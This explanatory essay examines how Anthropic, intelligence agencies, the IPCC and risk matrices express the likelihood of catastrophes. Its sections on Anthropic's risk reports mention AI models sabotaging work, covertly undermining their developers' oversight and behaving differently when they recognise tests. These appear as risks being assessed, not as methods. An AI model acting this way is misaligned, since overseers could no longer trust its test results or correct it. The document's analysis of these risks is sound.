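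### Anthropic's likelihood phrases

Anthropic has rated the risk from its models in words since at least October 2025, when *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the models the company had deployed that summer. Four months later, Anthropic published a *Risk Report* (2026), the first under version 3 of its policy, which rated four kinds of danger. It published another *Risk Report* (2026) in August, and Axios reported that one rating had gone up (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

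| Date | Danger | Anthropic's phrase |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Misaligned models act in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe | "very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | Sabotage by a model inside an organisation | "Very low but not negligible" |
| February 2026 | Automated research that speeds up technical progress dangerously | "Very low" |
| February 2026 | Known types of chemical or biological weapon | "Very low but not negligible" |
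| February 2026 | Novel chemical or biological weapons | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" |
| August 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | "low" |

("Misaligned" models pursue goals or take actions that their developers did not intend.)

The February summary gives no percentage or time period for any of these phrases. Anthropic does define catastrophic risk by the size of the harm. The term covers the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, and Anthropic deliberately avoids the specific thresholds that some laws use. It illustrates the likelihood of sabotage with two cases. Serious harm would be "very unlikely" if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people reviewed everything they did, and "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little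 oversight. These cases show which facts would change the rating, but leave unclear whether "very unlikely" means one in a hundred or one in a million, and readers interpret such phrases very differently.

Anthropic does give one figure in its discussion of sabotage, where it prioritizes sabotage that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least 50% relative to its previous level. If that likelihood was 2%, sabotage would raise it to 3%, and if it was 0.02%, to 0.03%. The rating of "very low but not negligible" thus applies to an event that makes catastrophe more likely, and readers can't tell from the rating alone how much that event adds to the chance of catastrophe. If the chance of the sabotage is 1%, it would add 0.01 percentage points in the first case and 0.0001 in the second.

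Anthropic also assesses both "marginal" risk, which its models add to the risk from other developers' systems, and "absolute" risk, which the whole industry would pose if every developer behaved as Anthropic does. AI's place in a ranking of world hazards such as asteroids depends on the total risk, which marginal risk can understate. If two companies sell equally capable models and a terrorist could use either, withdrawing one barely changes the danger, so the marginal risk from each is close to zero, but the two together may still pose a large risk. If ten developers each independently had a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, which many people might call very low, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.995^10, or about 4.9%.

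Anthropic has used the word "low" in more than one way. In February, it summarized all four ratings as "low", although three of them were some form of "very low". In the system card published with Claude Mythos 5, it wrote that its assessment of alignment risk "remains that risk is low". By August, "low" marked an increase from "very low", which the company attributed to recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios. A reader who saw only the word "low" in each document would have missed the increase.

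### Reasoning with words

The August report also combines four verbal ratings into one, each based on a different line of evidence. It concludes that unnoticed severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment each support a rating of "unlikely", while experiments with deliberately bad training and the training of the current models each support "somewhat unlikely".

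Whether four moderate phrases add up to a strong one depends on how independent they are. Let "unlikely" mean 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, and "somewhat unlikely" mean 40%, or 2 to 3. Suppose each figure is what someone who started at even odds would believe after seeing that line of evidence alone. If the four lines are independent, the odds multiply:

1/4 × 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/36

Odds of 1 to 36 equal a chance of about 2.7%, so "very unlikely" is reasonable. But if all four lines could fail for the same reason, the later ones add little, and the chance stays closer to 20%.

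Anthropic argues that its models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight. If a model did have them, a clean test record would be weak evidence of good behaviour, since a badly misaligned model could have produced the same record. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its assessment, that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. It also says that if this kind of misalignment did exist, its last line of defence would be only "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm. Stating these claims separately makes it easier to see where the argument could fail than a rating of "low" alone would, but without numbers nobody can check whether the claims support the overall rating.

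### METR's reviews and the factor of two

The rating for automated research has had the closest outside scrutiny. In May, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed the February report's case for "very low" and concluded that the report did not adequately support that rating. METR was judging the argument, and the rating could still be right.

For the August report, Anthropic used a warning threshold based on speed, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) quotes as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". Anthropic reported that its research had not reached that pace, but that it was less confident of this than before. It had also revised the threshold since its previous risk report, so this result is hard to compare with earlier ones.

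In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the commentator Brinsa (2026) compared the public version of the report with a private version that METR saw. Anthropic said publicly that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two, and thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, though it was plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

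A figure of 1.97 is 1.5% below the threshold, a gap much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. Reporting only whether the figure is above or below the threshold leaves out most of what Anthropic knew. The British register has the same weakness, since a 4.9% chance and a 5.1% chance get different scores, but its readers know which percentages each band covers.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July "were low", but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the warning threshold. These findings are compatible because the threshold marks a pace of research at which danger may start to build up, whereas the rating is about the harm that the models in use at the time might cause. A warning can therefore be due even when the probability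 of catastrophe is low. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review, so outsiders can't fully repeat the assessment.

### What European rules ask for

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, which applies to the most capable general models, requires every signatory to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm from four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also set risk tiers, defined at least partly by measurable capabilities, and include at least one tier that the model has not reached.

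The code lets companies choose the format of the estimate. A company may give a single verbal score such as "moderate", a verbal matrix that combines "unlikely" with "high" impact, or a numerical matrix with ranges of percentages and of damage in euros. The two verbal formats would satisfy the code but would not allow readers to compare the risk from AI with the risk from an asteroid. The numerical matrix would allow a rough comparison if the company also stated the event and the period. Meta declined to sign the code in July 2025.

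The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) found that "probability", "severity" and "combination" each have several reasonable meanings, and that neither the Act nor the European Commission's guidelines give a method for calculating risk.

A 40% chance of rain could mean that it rains at some point on 40% of such days, or that there is a 40% chance of rain at any given minute, in which case some rain during the day is almost certain. Estimates of harm from AI systems can be ambiguous in the same way. The chance that a single chatbot conversation causes harm may be tiny, while the chance that some conversation causes harm during the year is much higher, because many people use the system many times.

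Suppose, for illustration, that one conversation in 100 million leads to a serious injury and that users hold a billion conversations a year. The chance of a serious injury from each conversation is 0.000001%. If conversations are independent, the chance of at least one in the year is 1 − (1 − 0.00000001)^1,000,000,000, or about 99.995%. On the British bands, the chance per conversation would score 1 and the chance per year would score 5, even though the system and how people use it are the same.

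Companies have a reason to prefer the first figure. Under the AI Act, providers can escape the stricter rules for a system in a sensitive field by arguing that it poses no significant risk. Gasiola and colleagues use the term "risk hacking" for choosing the interpretation that gives the most convenient answer. A company can also do this by estimating probability purely from past frequency. If a harm has never appeared in the data, its estimated probability is zero, which rewards a company for collecting less data. This method would be especially bad for estimating extinction, since nobody could ever record a case. The alternative is to start from a prior, an initial estimate that later evidence revises, so that an event without precedent can still have a chance above zero. Gasiola and colleagues recommend making estimates under several interpretations.

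They also argue that the Act implies a "severity-first" approach, in which a regulator considers how bad a harm would be before considering how likely it is. The Act prohibits some practices, such as most police use of live facial recognition in public places, because of their effect on people's rights, however unlikely a particular harm is. Multiplying probability by severity could give such practices a low risk rating.

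Whether an assessment considers likelihood or severity first can change the result. The Lancet Commission and the British register both drop very improbable events at the start, so they never compared asteroids with AI on severity. An assessment that started with severity would keep both asteroid impact and AI catastrophe on the list until someone had estimated the chance of each. The Act's definition concerns health, safety and fundamental rights rather than the ranking of world hazards, but the same point applies to any list that drops items before comparing them.

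### Testing a model or estimating a risk

Companies can reasonably base their rules on capability, because they can test it before release, get an answer within weeks and let outsiders repeat the test. Nobody can check a forecast of an unprecedented catastrophe this way. A company that promised to keep the risk below one in 100,000 a year could meet the promise on paper by adjusting a few assumptions, as the 700-fold range in the biology example suggests. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds because risk estimates are still unreliable.

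Most companies have published the second part of that recommendation without the first. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain that organisations in other industries usually set their criteria for acceptable risk first, then analyse likelihood and consequences and compare the results with those criteria. They find that emerging practice in AI safety often departs from established frameworks and may undermine them, although they note that most standards for AI date from before today's general-purpose models. If a company doesn't say what level of risk it accepts, outsiders can't tell why it set a threshold where it did. One company could require extra safeguards for a capability that another considers too dangerous to release, and both could defend their choices.

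The tests are also less reliable than the argument for them implies. In February, Anthropic expected its methods for assessing research ability to "saturate", meaning that models would score too close to the maximum for a test to distinguish a capable model from a much more capable one. In August it acknowledged that models might recognise tests more often than it had believed. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the result can be misleading. Capability is still easier to measure than the yearly chance of catastrophe, but this advantage shrinks as models improve.

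Anthropic's own ratings weaken the claim that likelihood is too uncertain to state, because "very low" is already an estimate of likelihood. A company that can defend that rating must believe the chance is below some level. It could publish that level with a wide range around it, and quantitative risk models are one way to derive the range. Publishing the range would not add uncertainty, and it would let other people see and dispute how uncertain the estimate is.

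The size of the range matters because Anthropic uses the ratings to justify what it does. In the February report, it concluded that its development and deployment of AI passed "a societal cost-benefit test" and described the risks as low. As an illustration, if the catastrophe killed all eight billion people alive, a 0.001% chance of it would mean an expected loss of 80,000 lives, and a 1% chance would mean 80 million. Some readers would call both chances very low, but the benefits needed to outweigh the second are a thousand times larger.

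## What do people understand by "very unlikely"?

In March 1951 an American intelligence report warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials behind the report, what odds that meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the diplomat, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what odds they had in mind. As he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

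Kent and a colleague responded with a table that assigned odds to five phrases. The lowest, "almost certainly not", meant a 7% chance, give or take five percentage points. Kent did not apply the table consistently. The table's range for that phrase goes up to 12%, but in a note beside it he put the chance at 5% or less.

Kent also wanted analysts to reserve the word "possible" for events whose odds they couldn't estimate, and never to put an adjective in front of it. Under this rule, an analyst who thought nobody could estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe would call it only "possible". Kent recognized that readers who had met too many trivial possibilities might not plan for an important one.

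Kent's table did not become standard in his time. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark reported a survey in which people broadly agreed on the meaning of "probable" and some equivalents but disagreed widely about other expressions.

### Three official vocabularies

American and British intelligence agencies now publish lists like Kent's, as does the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research. The table gives the three lowest standard terms from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) directive *Analytic Standards* (2015), the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), and the IPCC's sixth assessment.

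| Vocabulary | Lowest | Second-lowest | Third-lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence | "almost no chance" or "remote": 1% to 5% | "very unlikely" or "highly improbable": 5% to 20% | "unlikely" or "improbable": 20% to 45% |
| UK intelligence | "remote chance": above 0% to about 5% | "highly unlikely": about 10% to 20% | "unlikely": about 25% to 35% |
| IPCC | "exceptionally unlikely": 0% to 1% | "very unlikely": 0% to 10% | "unlikely": 0% to 33% |

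A 15% chance is "very unlikely" to an American intelligence analyst but only "unlikely" to a climate scientist. A 2% chance is "very unlikely" to the climate scientist and "remote" to the analyst. The British list doesn't contain "very unlikely" at all, and it has no term for chances between about 5% and 10%. The IPCC's terms overlap, so anything "exceptionally unlikely" is also "very unlikely" and "unlikely". (The IPCC sometimes adds "extremely unlikely", for 0% to 5%.)

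In its August 2026 report, Anthropic called unnoticed severe misalignment "very unlikely", but readers can't tell which of these meanings, if any, it intended. On the American scale, the phrase would mean a chance of at least one in 20.

### What readers take the words to mean

Publishing a list helps only if readers know about it and use it. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested this with 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community. Each read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report, such as one calling an abrupt change in ocean circulation "very unlikely" this century. For each sentence, they estimated the probability the authors had in mind and the lowest and highest values the authors might have meant. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could click to open the IPCC's conversion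 table, and the rest saw a range of percentages beside each term.

Among the volunteers who saw no numbers in the sentences, the median estimate was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely", although the official maximum for "very unlikely" is 10%. Among those who saw percentages in the sentences, the medians were 24% for "unlikely" and 17% for "very unlikely". More than half of this second group still put "very unlikely" above 10%.

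The conversion table did little to bring people's understanding of "very unlikely" into line with the official range. About 5% of the volunteers without the table gave a range that fell entirely within the official one, compared with 7.5% of those who could consult it.

Many volunteers also put the terms in the wrong order, for example by giving "very unlikely" a higher number than "unlikely". Among those who saw no numbers in the text, 64% made at least one such reversal, compared with 50% of those who saw them. A scale made of words may therefore fail to convey even the order of the hazards.

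Awkward wording probably explains little of the result. The experimenters had changed "likely" to "unlikely" in a few sentences, which produced double negatives such as "unlikely that there has not been significant anthropogenic warming". Confusion over these could have raised the estimates, but Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term. The team later repeated the experiment with samples from 24 countries, and Budescu (2016) reported that the public in every sample read the IPCC's terms as much closer to 50% than the IPCC had intended.

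Results for intelligence reports are more encouraging, partly because the official American probability ranges don't overlap one another. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) recruited 924 people, just over half of them in Australia, to read eight statements from US intelligence reports. They compared each reader's range with the official one by dividing the span the two ranges share by the total span they cover. For example, if a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% to 15% and the official range is 5% to 20%, the ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover, an overlap of 53%.

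| What readers saw | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Words, with a link to the official table | 39% | 64% |
| Words, with the range in a pop-up | 40% | 65% |
| Words, with the range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half of the people who had a link to the table ever opened it, and those who did used it for an average of two statements out of eight. The pop-up did no better, although the instructions mentioned it. People also disagreed more about negative terms than positive ones. The standard deviation of their best estimates, which measures spread, was about 21 percentage points for "very unlikely" and 13 for "very likely". Wintle and colleagues suggest that people get less practice with unlikely events because events that happen are more noticeable than events that don't. If so, readers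 agree least on the words needed to describe rare catastrophes.

These experiments did not show whether the words add anything when numbers are given. Researchers tested this with about 1,200 adults in Canada and the United States, using NATO's scale, on which "unlikely" means 10% to 40% and "likely" means 60% to 90%. Each person read a forecast about whether half of a group of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive or die, with the likelihood given as a word, a numerical range or both. The range alone worked as well as the range with the word, and each worked much better than the word alone.

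When readers saw only the word, their median estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" were both close to 50%, even though they had just seen a scale. This was partly because some people answered exactly 50%, which may have meant that they didn't know. When the researchers excluded these people, the medians moved into the official ranges. About one in ten of those who saw only words gave 50% as their best, lowest and highest estimate, which suggests that they couldn't turn the word into a number. Scores on a numeracy test did not explain this.

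That experiment also compared NATO's full scale with a version that listed the terms in order but left out the percentages, as some risk matrices do. Including the percentages made no clear difference to participants' best estimates. An organisation that carefully defines its bands in an annex may therefore communicate little better than one that does not define them.

### Building a scale from readers' own usage

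If readers won't adopt the official meanings, an organisation could redefine its terms to match how readers already understand them. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2015), Ho, Budescu and colleagues used more than 300 Americans' estimates for four of the IPCC's terms to find where one term ended and the next began. This produced a band of 0% to 15% for "very unlikely" and, by their preferred method, 15% to 40% for "unlikely". When they tested the new bands on estimates from British and Australian readers, between 40% and 50% of the estimates fell within them, depending on the method and the country, compared with about a quarter for the IPCC's own bands.

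Ho and colleagues repeated the exercise with professionals. They built a scale from the answers of 34 Canadian intelligence analysts and tested it on 27 British ones. The new scale matched 79% of the British analysts' judgements, while the official American and British scales of the time matched 53% and 56%.

Some of this improvement comes from making the bands wider, because a reader's interpretation is more likely to fall within a wider band. The new band for "very unlikely" runs from 0% to 15%, compared with the IPCC's 0% to 10%. The loss of precision may be acceptable for ordinary forecasts, but it is a serious drawback for catastrophes. Every estimate of extinction risk from AI quoted so far could fit inside the new band, from the superforecasters' 0.4% by 2100 to Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" within a decade. Readers would understand the term better, but it would not help them tell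 these estimates apart.

Professional analysts also had trouble with the lowest terms. Asked which probability best fitted "remote chance", the British analysts answered about 17% on average and the Canadians 23%. The Canadians gave "very unlikely" a slightly lower average, 19%. A few very high answers probably raised these averages, as the standard deviation for "remote chance" was around 31 points in both groups. Even so, Ho and colleagues concluded that the Canadian analysts treated the two terms as synonyms, although the American scale puts them in separate bands.

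The UK government's current yardstick is newer than this work. The government says that academic research informed the terms and that they align "as closely as possible" with an average reader's understanding. The match may not be very close for "remote chance". The yardstick caps that term at about 5%, well below the average that British analysts gave in 2015, and members of the public have less practice with the term than analysts do.

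### Very small probabilities

A chance of one in 30 is about 3.3%, which is close to the AI specialists' estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 and about 33,000 times as large as one in a million. On the British yardstick, both are a "remote chance". The lowest term on the American scale, "almost no chance", has a printed range of 1% to 5%. One in a million falls below that range, but an analyst who had to choose a term would presumably use "almost no chance" for both. The IPCC's scale can separate them, as "very unlikely" and "exceptionally unlikely", but one in 101 would share the lowest term with one in a million.

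If both chances referred to human extinction, the expected losses would differ by the same factor of 33,000, but a reader who saw "remote chance" beside both could not see the difference.

The habit of reading low terms as closer to 50% than intended makes matters worse, because it exaggerates the rarest events the most. Suppose a reader takes "remote chance" to mean 17%, as the average British analyst does. That overstates a chance of one in 30 by a factor of about five, and a chance of one in a million by a factor of about 170,000. Two hazards with those chances would then seem equally likely. If the first is AI and the second is an asteroid impact, the reader will worry too much about both, especially asteroids.

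Intelligence agencies have an understandable reason for not subdividing chances below 5%. They usually ask questions such as whether a government will fall or an army will attack, and secret evidence rarely lets anyone distinguish a chance of one in 1,000 from one in 10,000. Problems arise when a scale designed for such questions is used for other purposes. The Cabinet Office has used the British yardstick to score attacks for the National Risk Register, although the register does at least split the lowest band into three.

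Words for medical risks can also be misunderstood. In 1996 Kenneth Calman, then England's Chief Medical Officer, proposed calling a risk "high" above 1%, "moderate" from 0.01% to 1%, and "low" below 0.01%. But when psychologists asked students and doctors what the words meant to them, the answers were around 40% to 50% for "high risk" and around 5% to 10% for "low risk". If a doctor followed Calman's scale and described a risk of less than one in 10,000 as "low", the patient might think it was one in ten.

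Adding a number to the word may not fully solve this. Knapp, Gardner and Woolf (2016) told people about the side effects of a cancer treatment, using either a number alone ("up to 1 in 10") or the number with a word such as "common". People overestimated the risk in both cases, but by far more when they also saw the word. With NATO's scale, however, adding the word did no harm. This may be because "common" suggests something much more frequent than one in ten, whereas "likely" fits 60% to 90% reasonably well. If so, words mislead people most when their everyday meaning is far from the number, as it nearly always is for a chance of one in a million.

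The main experiments on probability words can't show how people understand chances this small, because their answer formats were too coarse. Volunteers in Illinois marked their estimates on a slider 11.5 centimetres long, where one in 1,000 is about a tenth of a millimetre from the end. The Canadian analysts rated probabilities in steps of ten percentage points, so any who took "remote chance" to mean one in 1,000 may have had no way to record it. The experiments are good evidence that readers disagree and that many give low terms far too high a probability, but weak evidence about whether anyone would distinguish "very unlikely" from "exceptionally unlikely" if both chances were well below 1%.

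### Severity and background frequency

The same reader can also give one phrase different meanings for different events. Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox (1986) found that people attach a higher number to a probability word when the event it describes is more common. A "good chance" of rain might suggest 70% in Manchester and 30% in Cairo, because people treat the phrase partly as an adjustment to the base rate, which is how likely they already thought rain was.

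Severity also matters, though researchers disagree about how. Severe events tend to be rare, so the effect of severity is easy to confuse with the effect of rarity. Weber and Hilton (1990) found that, after allowing for how common an event was, people interpreted likelihood phrases as higher probabilities when the consequences were worse. Harris and Corner (2011) found the same in experiments on environmental risks. One explanation is that people understate the chance of bad outcomes out of tact. Doctors sometimes say that a tumour is "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is, and a patient who knows this will assume that the chance is higher than the word suggests.

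Patt and Schrag (2003) described an effect that could work in the opposite direction. People tend to use stronger language for graver events, so a listener who expects exaggeration may assume the chance is lower than the words suggest. According to Budescu and colleagues, Patt and Schrag suspected that this could lead the public to underestimate the probabilities in IPCC reports. Both accounts may be right, for different speakers. People may infer a higher probability from a cautious phrase when it comes from a doctor, or from a company describing its own product, than when it comes from a campaigner.

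None of these experiments covered AI catastrophe or asteroid impacts, so what follows is an inference. Suppose an expert panel calls both extinction from AI and extinction from an asteroid "very unlikely", and a reader has to decide which is the bigger danger.

Severity should make little difference here because the outcome is the same, so any effect should raise or lower both readings together. It would matter if the panel compared extinction from AI with an asteroid that destroyed one city. Going by Weber and Hilton's findings, the greater severity of extinction would then raise the reading for AI relative to the one for the asteroid, but readers who discounted for exaggeration would lower it.

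People probably read "very unlikely" as a different chance for asteroids than for AI catastrophe, even when the outcome is the same, because they have different ideas of how often each happens. Most people know that giant impacts are extremely rare, which should lower the chance they have in mind for asteroids. There is no similar record for AI catastrophe. Some readers may reason that it has never happened, also start near zero, and settle on about the same chance as for asteroids. Others may start from films, or from news of AI agents breaking into companies' computers, and read the same words as a much higher chance. Overall, this effect probably makes people read the phrase as a higher chance for AI than for asteroids, although the effect could be small for a phrase as low as "very unlikely".

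Readers tend to interpret "very unlikely" as closer to 50% than the panel intended, which makes it harder to compare risks that share the label. Suppose the panel calls extinction from AI and from an asteroid "very unlikely", but thinks AI is much more likely to cause it. A reader who takes both to be, say, 20% will miss that difference. If the panel instead thinks an asteroid is much more likely, the reader will overestimate the risk from AI more than the risk from an asteroid.

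Using one phrase for both hazards therefore leaves sceptical and worried readers to rank them according to what they already believed. Some evidence from climate science fits this. According to Wintle and colleagues, Budescu's later studies found that people's interpretations of IPCC terms varied with their ideology and their beliefs about climate change. However, Wintle and colleagues' own study found no link between political orientation and best estimates for intelligence reports, and the Illinois experiment found no consistent pattern with environmental attitudes, so the effect may depend on how politically divisive the subject is.

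Phrases also influence decisions in ways that a table converting them to probabilities doesn't capture. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which people read that a medical treatment either had "some possibility" of working or was "quite uncertain" to work. A separate group had assigned the two phrases the same probability, but almost three times as many people endorsed the treatment when they read "some possibility". That phrase directs attention to success, while "quite uncertain" directs it to failure.

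Some phrases in warnings about AI prompt readers to think about how a catastrophe might happen, and others about why it won't. A forecaster who puts the chance of losing control of AI at 2% could honestly use either kind, calling it a "meaningful risk" or "very unlikely". Anthropic's "very low but not negligible" combines the two. Two experts who agree on the probability could therefore seem to disagree because they chose different phrases.

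### The case for words

People still have good reasons to use words. The UK government says its analysts use terms instead of percentages because most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look more precise than it is. This concern applies even more strongly to AI catastrophe, which has no past cases, so a forecast of 2.7% might give the false impression that it was based on measurements.

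Vague terms also let people who disagree issue a joint statement. Budescu and colleagues point out that the IPCC's terms help its authors agree on wording despite their differences, because a vague word fits many different numbers. Without some flexibility, hundreds of scientists might never sign the same report. But readers can't tell whether the authors broadly agree or hold very different views. The one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI attracted a similarly wide range of signatories, including one who didn't expect extinction.

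Kent's opponents, whom he called "poets", made a more basic objection. One of them accused him of giving language "a bogus precision" through artificial definitions. They also argued that many readers are poets too, and will miss a defined meaning however hard the writer works to convey it. The later experiments partly support them, since defining the words in a separate table helps readers very little. But putting the numbers in the sentence does help, which suggests that readers can take in a precise meaning when they don't have to look it up.

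Erev and Cohen (1990) found that most people preferred to give probabilities in words but to receive them as numbers. Later work found that the preference for receiving numbers weakens when nobody knows the probability precisely, as is the case with AI. Speakers may also prefer words partly because a vague forecast is hard to prove wrong. Ho and colleagues make a related point about the law, where putting a number on "reasonable doubt" could expose errors of judgement that the phrase conceals.

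Numbers are ambiguous too. A reader may take "5%" to mean exactly, about, at least or at most 5%. But these misunderstandings are usually small compared with the gap between one in 30 and one in a million.

The objection that numbers imply false precision is also weaker against ranges than against single figures, because "between 0.01% and 3%" doesn't look like a measurement. Budescu and colleagues recommend printing a range beside every probability word and adjusting its width to the evidence. One "likely" event might carry a range of 66% to 85%, and a better-understood one 80% to 90%. Their volunteers who saw narrower ranges also gave narrower ranges themselves, averaging 12 percentage points wide for "very unlikely", compared with 20 among those who saw the official range. According to Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part I*, the IPCC later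 amended its guidelines, partly in response to this research.

A range in brackets can define a term or express the analyst's uncertainty about an event. In "remote chance (0% to 5%)", the numbers usually define the term, and the analyst may be confident that the chance is near 0.1%. A reader could easily mistake the range for the analyst's uncertainty. A company that wrote "very unlikely (0.01% to 3% by 2100)" would have to explain that the range was its actual estimate.

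British analysts partly address this problem by rating their confidence separately, as high, moderate or low, based on the quality of the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the situation is. Calling an asteroid impact a remote chance with high confidence, and an AI catastrophe a remote chance with low confidence, would tell readers something useful that the shared phrase leaves out. ODNI also has its analysts explain their confidence, but forbids them to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, in case readers confuse the two. Anthropic's "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" would break that rule. Its two halves convey different information, but neither indicates how high the risk might plausibly be.

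Wintle and colleagues describe an eight-year trial, from 2004 to 2011, in which a Canadian intelligence unit put a score out of ten beside each verbal forecast, such as "very unlikely (1/10)". Analysts resisted at first because they worried that readers would think they had calculated the figures scientifically. They got used to the numbers over time, and the manager who ran the trial found that the practice made people pay more attention to their judgements. Scores out of ten wouldn't help with extinction, because every hazard would probably get a zero. Odds such as "1 in 1,000" or "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 30" would distinguish the hazards.

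## When does a risk matrix put hazards in the wrong order?

A risk matrix can put hazards in the wrong order even when readers know exactly what each band means. The household's grid rates an 11% yearly chance of losing £600 as high and a 0.9% chance of losing £9,500 as low. The expected losses are £66 and £85.50 a year, so the grid rates the smaller risk higher, which is a rank reversal. The grid also rates the cracked screen and the house fire equally, an example of range compression, in which risks of very different sizes share a rating.

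The best-known analysis of these errors, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), works out how far a careful choice of colours can prevent them.

### Cox's three conditions

Cox colours the smallest risks green, the largest red and the rest yellow. He measures a risk by multiplying its likelihood by its severity, which gives the expected loss if the hazard has only one possible outcome. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the three conditions he sets:

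- Weak consistency: every risk in a red cell must be larger than every risk in a green cell.
- Betweenness: a small rise in likelihood and severity together must not move a hazard straight from green to red.
- Consistent colouring: risks of equal size should have the same colour. No grid can fully achieve this, because lines of equal risk are curved and the borders of cells are straight, so Cox applies it only to red and green. A cell can be yellow only if its risks overlap with those of both red and green cells, or if it separates red from green.

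Both of Cox's axes run from 0 to 1, where a severity of 1 is the worst possible loss. The table divides each axis into three equal bands and shows the range of likelihood times severity in each cell.

| | Severity 0 to 1/3 | Severity 1/3 to 2/3 | Severity 2/3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Likelihood 2/3 to 1** | 0 to 3/9: green | 2/9 to 6/9: yellow | 4/9 to 9/9: red |
| **Likelihood 1/3 to 2/3** | 0 to 2/9: green | 1/9 to 4/9: yellow | 2/9 to 6/9: yellow |
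| **Likelihood 0 to 1/3** | 0 to 1/9: green | 0 to 2/9: green | 0 to 3/9: green |

The lowest likelihood band includes chances close to zero, so every cell in the bottom row contains products of likelihood and severity close to zero, even in the most severe column. For example, a likelihood of 0.01 and a severity of 0.9 give 0.009. The bottom-left cell is green and contains products up to 1/9. If the bottom-right cell were red, some red risks would be smaller than some green ones, which would violate weak consistency. So no cell in the lowest likelihood band can be red, however many bands the grid has.

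The bottom row can only be yellow or green. It doesn't overlap with red, because no product of likelihood and severity in the row exceeds 3/9 and the red cell starts at 4/9. It also isn't needed as a buffer, because the row above already separates it from the red cell. Consistent colouring therefore makes the whole row green. The same argument with the axes swapped makes the least severe column green.

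According to Eight to Late, these are the only colours that satisfy all three conditions on a three-by-three grid. A four-by-four grid also has only one solution, with the bottom row and left column green, the four cells in the top-right corner red, and the remaining cells yellow.

Rare catastrophes belong in the lowest likelihood band, so a matrix that meets Cox's three conditions must rate them green, the lowest rating, however bad they are. On the four-by-four grid, a 24% chance of the worst possible loss is green, and its probability times its loss is 0.24. A 30% chance of a loss 30% as bad is rated higher, at yellow, even though its product is only 0.09. The matrix can reverse the order of these two hazards because weak consistency guarantees the correct order only between red and green.

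Cox's axes limit how badly a matrix can misrank a hazard. Severity can't exceed 1, so a hazard with a likelihood of 0.001 has a product of at most 0.001, and green is a reasonable colour for it. This limit is reassuring only if the maximum severity is not far above the other losses on the grid.

### Logarithmic bands and losses with no maximum

Many matrices use logarithmic bands, as the British register does. Levine proposed them as a remedy for range compression, according to Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*

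Suppose every band on both axes of a five-by-five grid has an upper limit five times its lower limit. The bottom row then doesn't reach zero, so Cox's argument against a red cell there no longer applies. Moving up one band in likelihood and down one in severity leaves the range of expected loss unchanged. A hazard that scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for severity therefore covers the same range as one that scores 3 for both, and should have the same colour.

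Adding the scores correctly ranks the rare catastrophe (1 + 5) and the middling hazard (3 + 3) equally, at 6. Multiplying them, as many organisations do, gives the catastrophe 5 and the middling hazard 9. A hazard that scores 2 and 3 also ranks above the catastrophe, by 6 to 5, although its range of expected loss is five times lower. On logarithmic bands, multiplication underrates hazards with one very low score, such as rare catastrophes.

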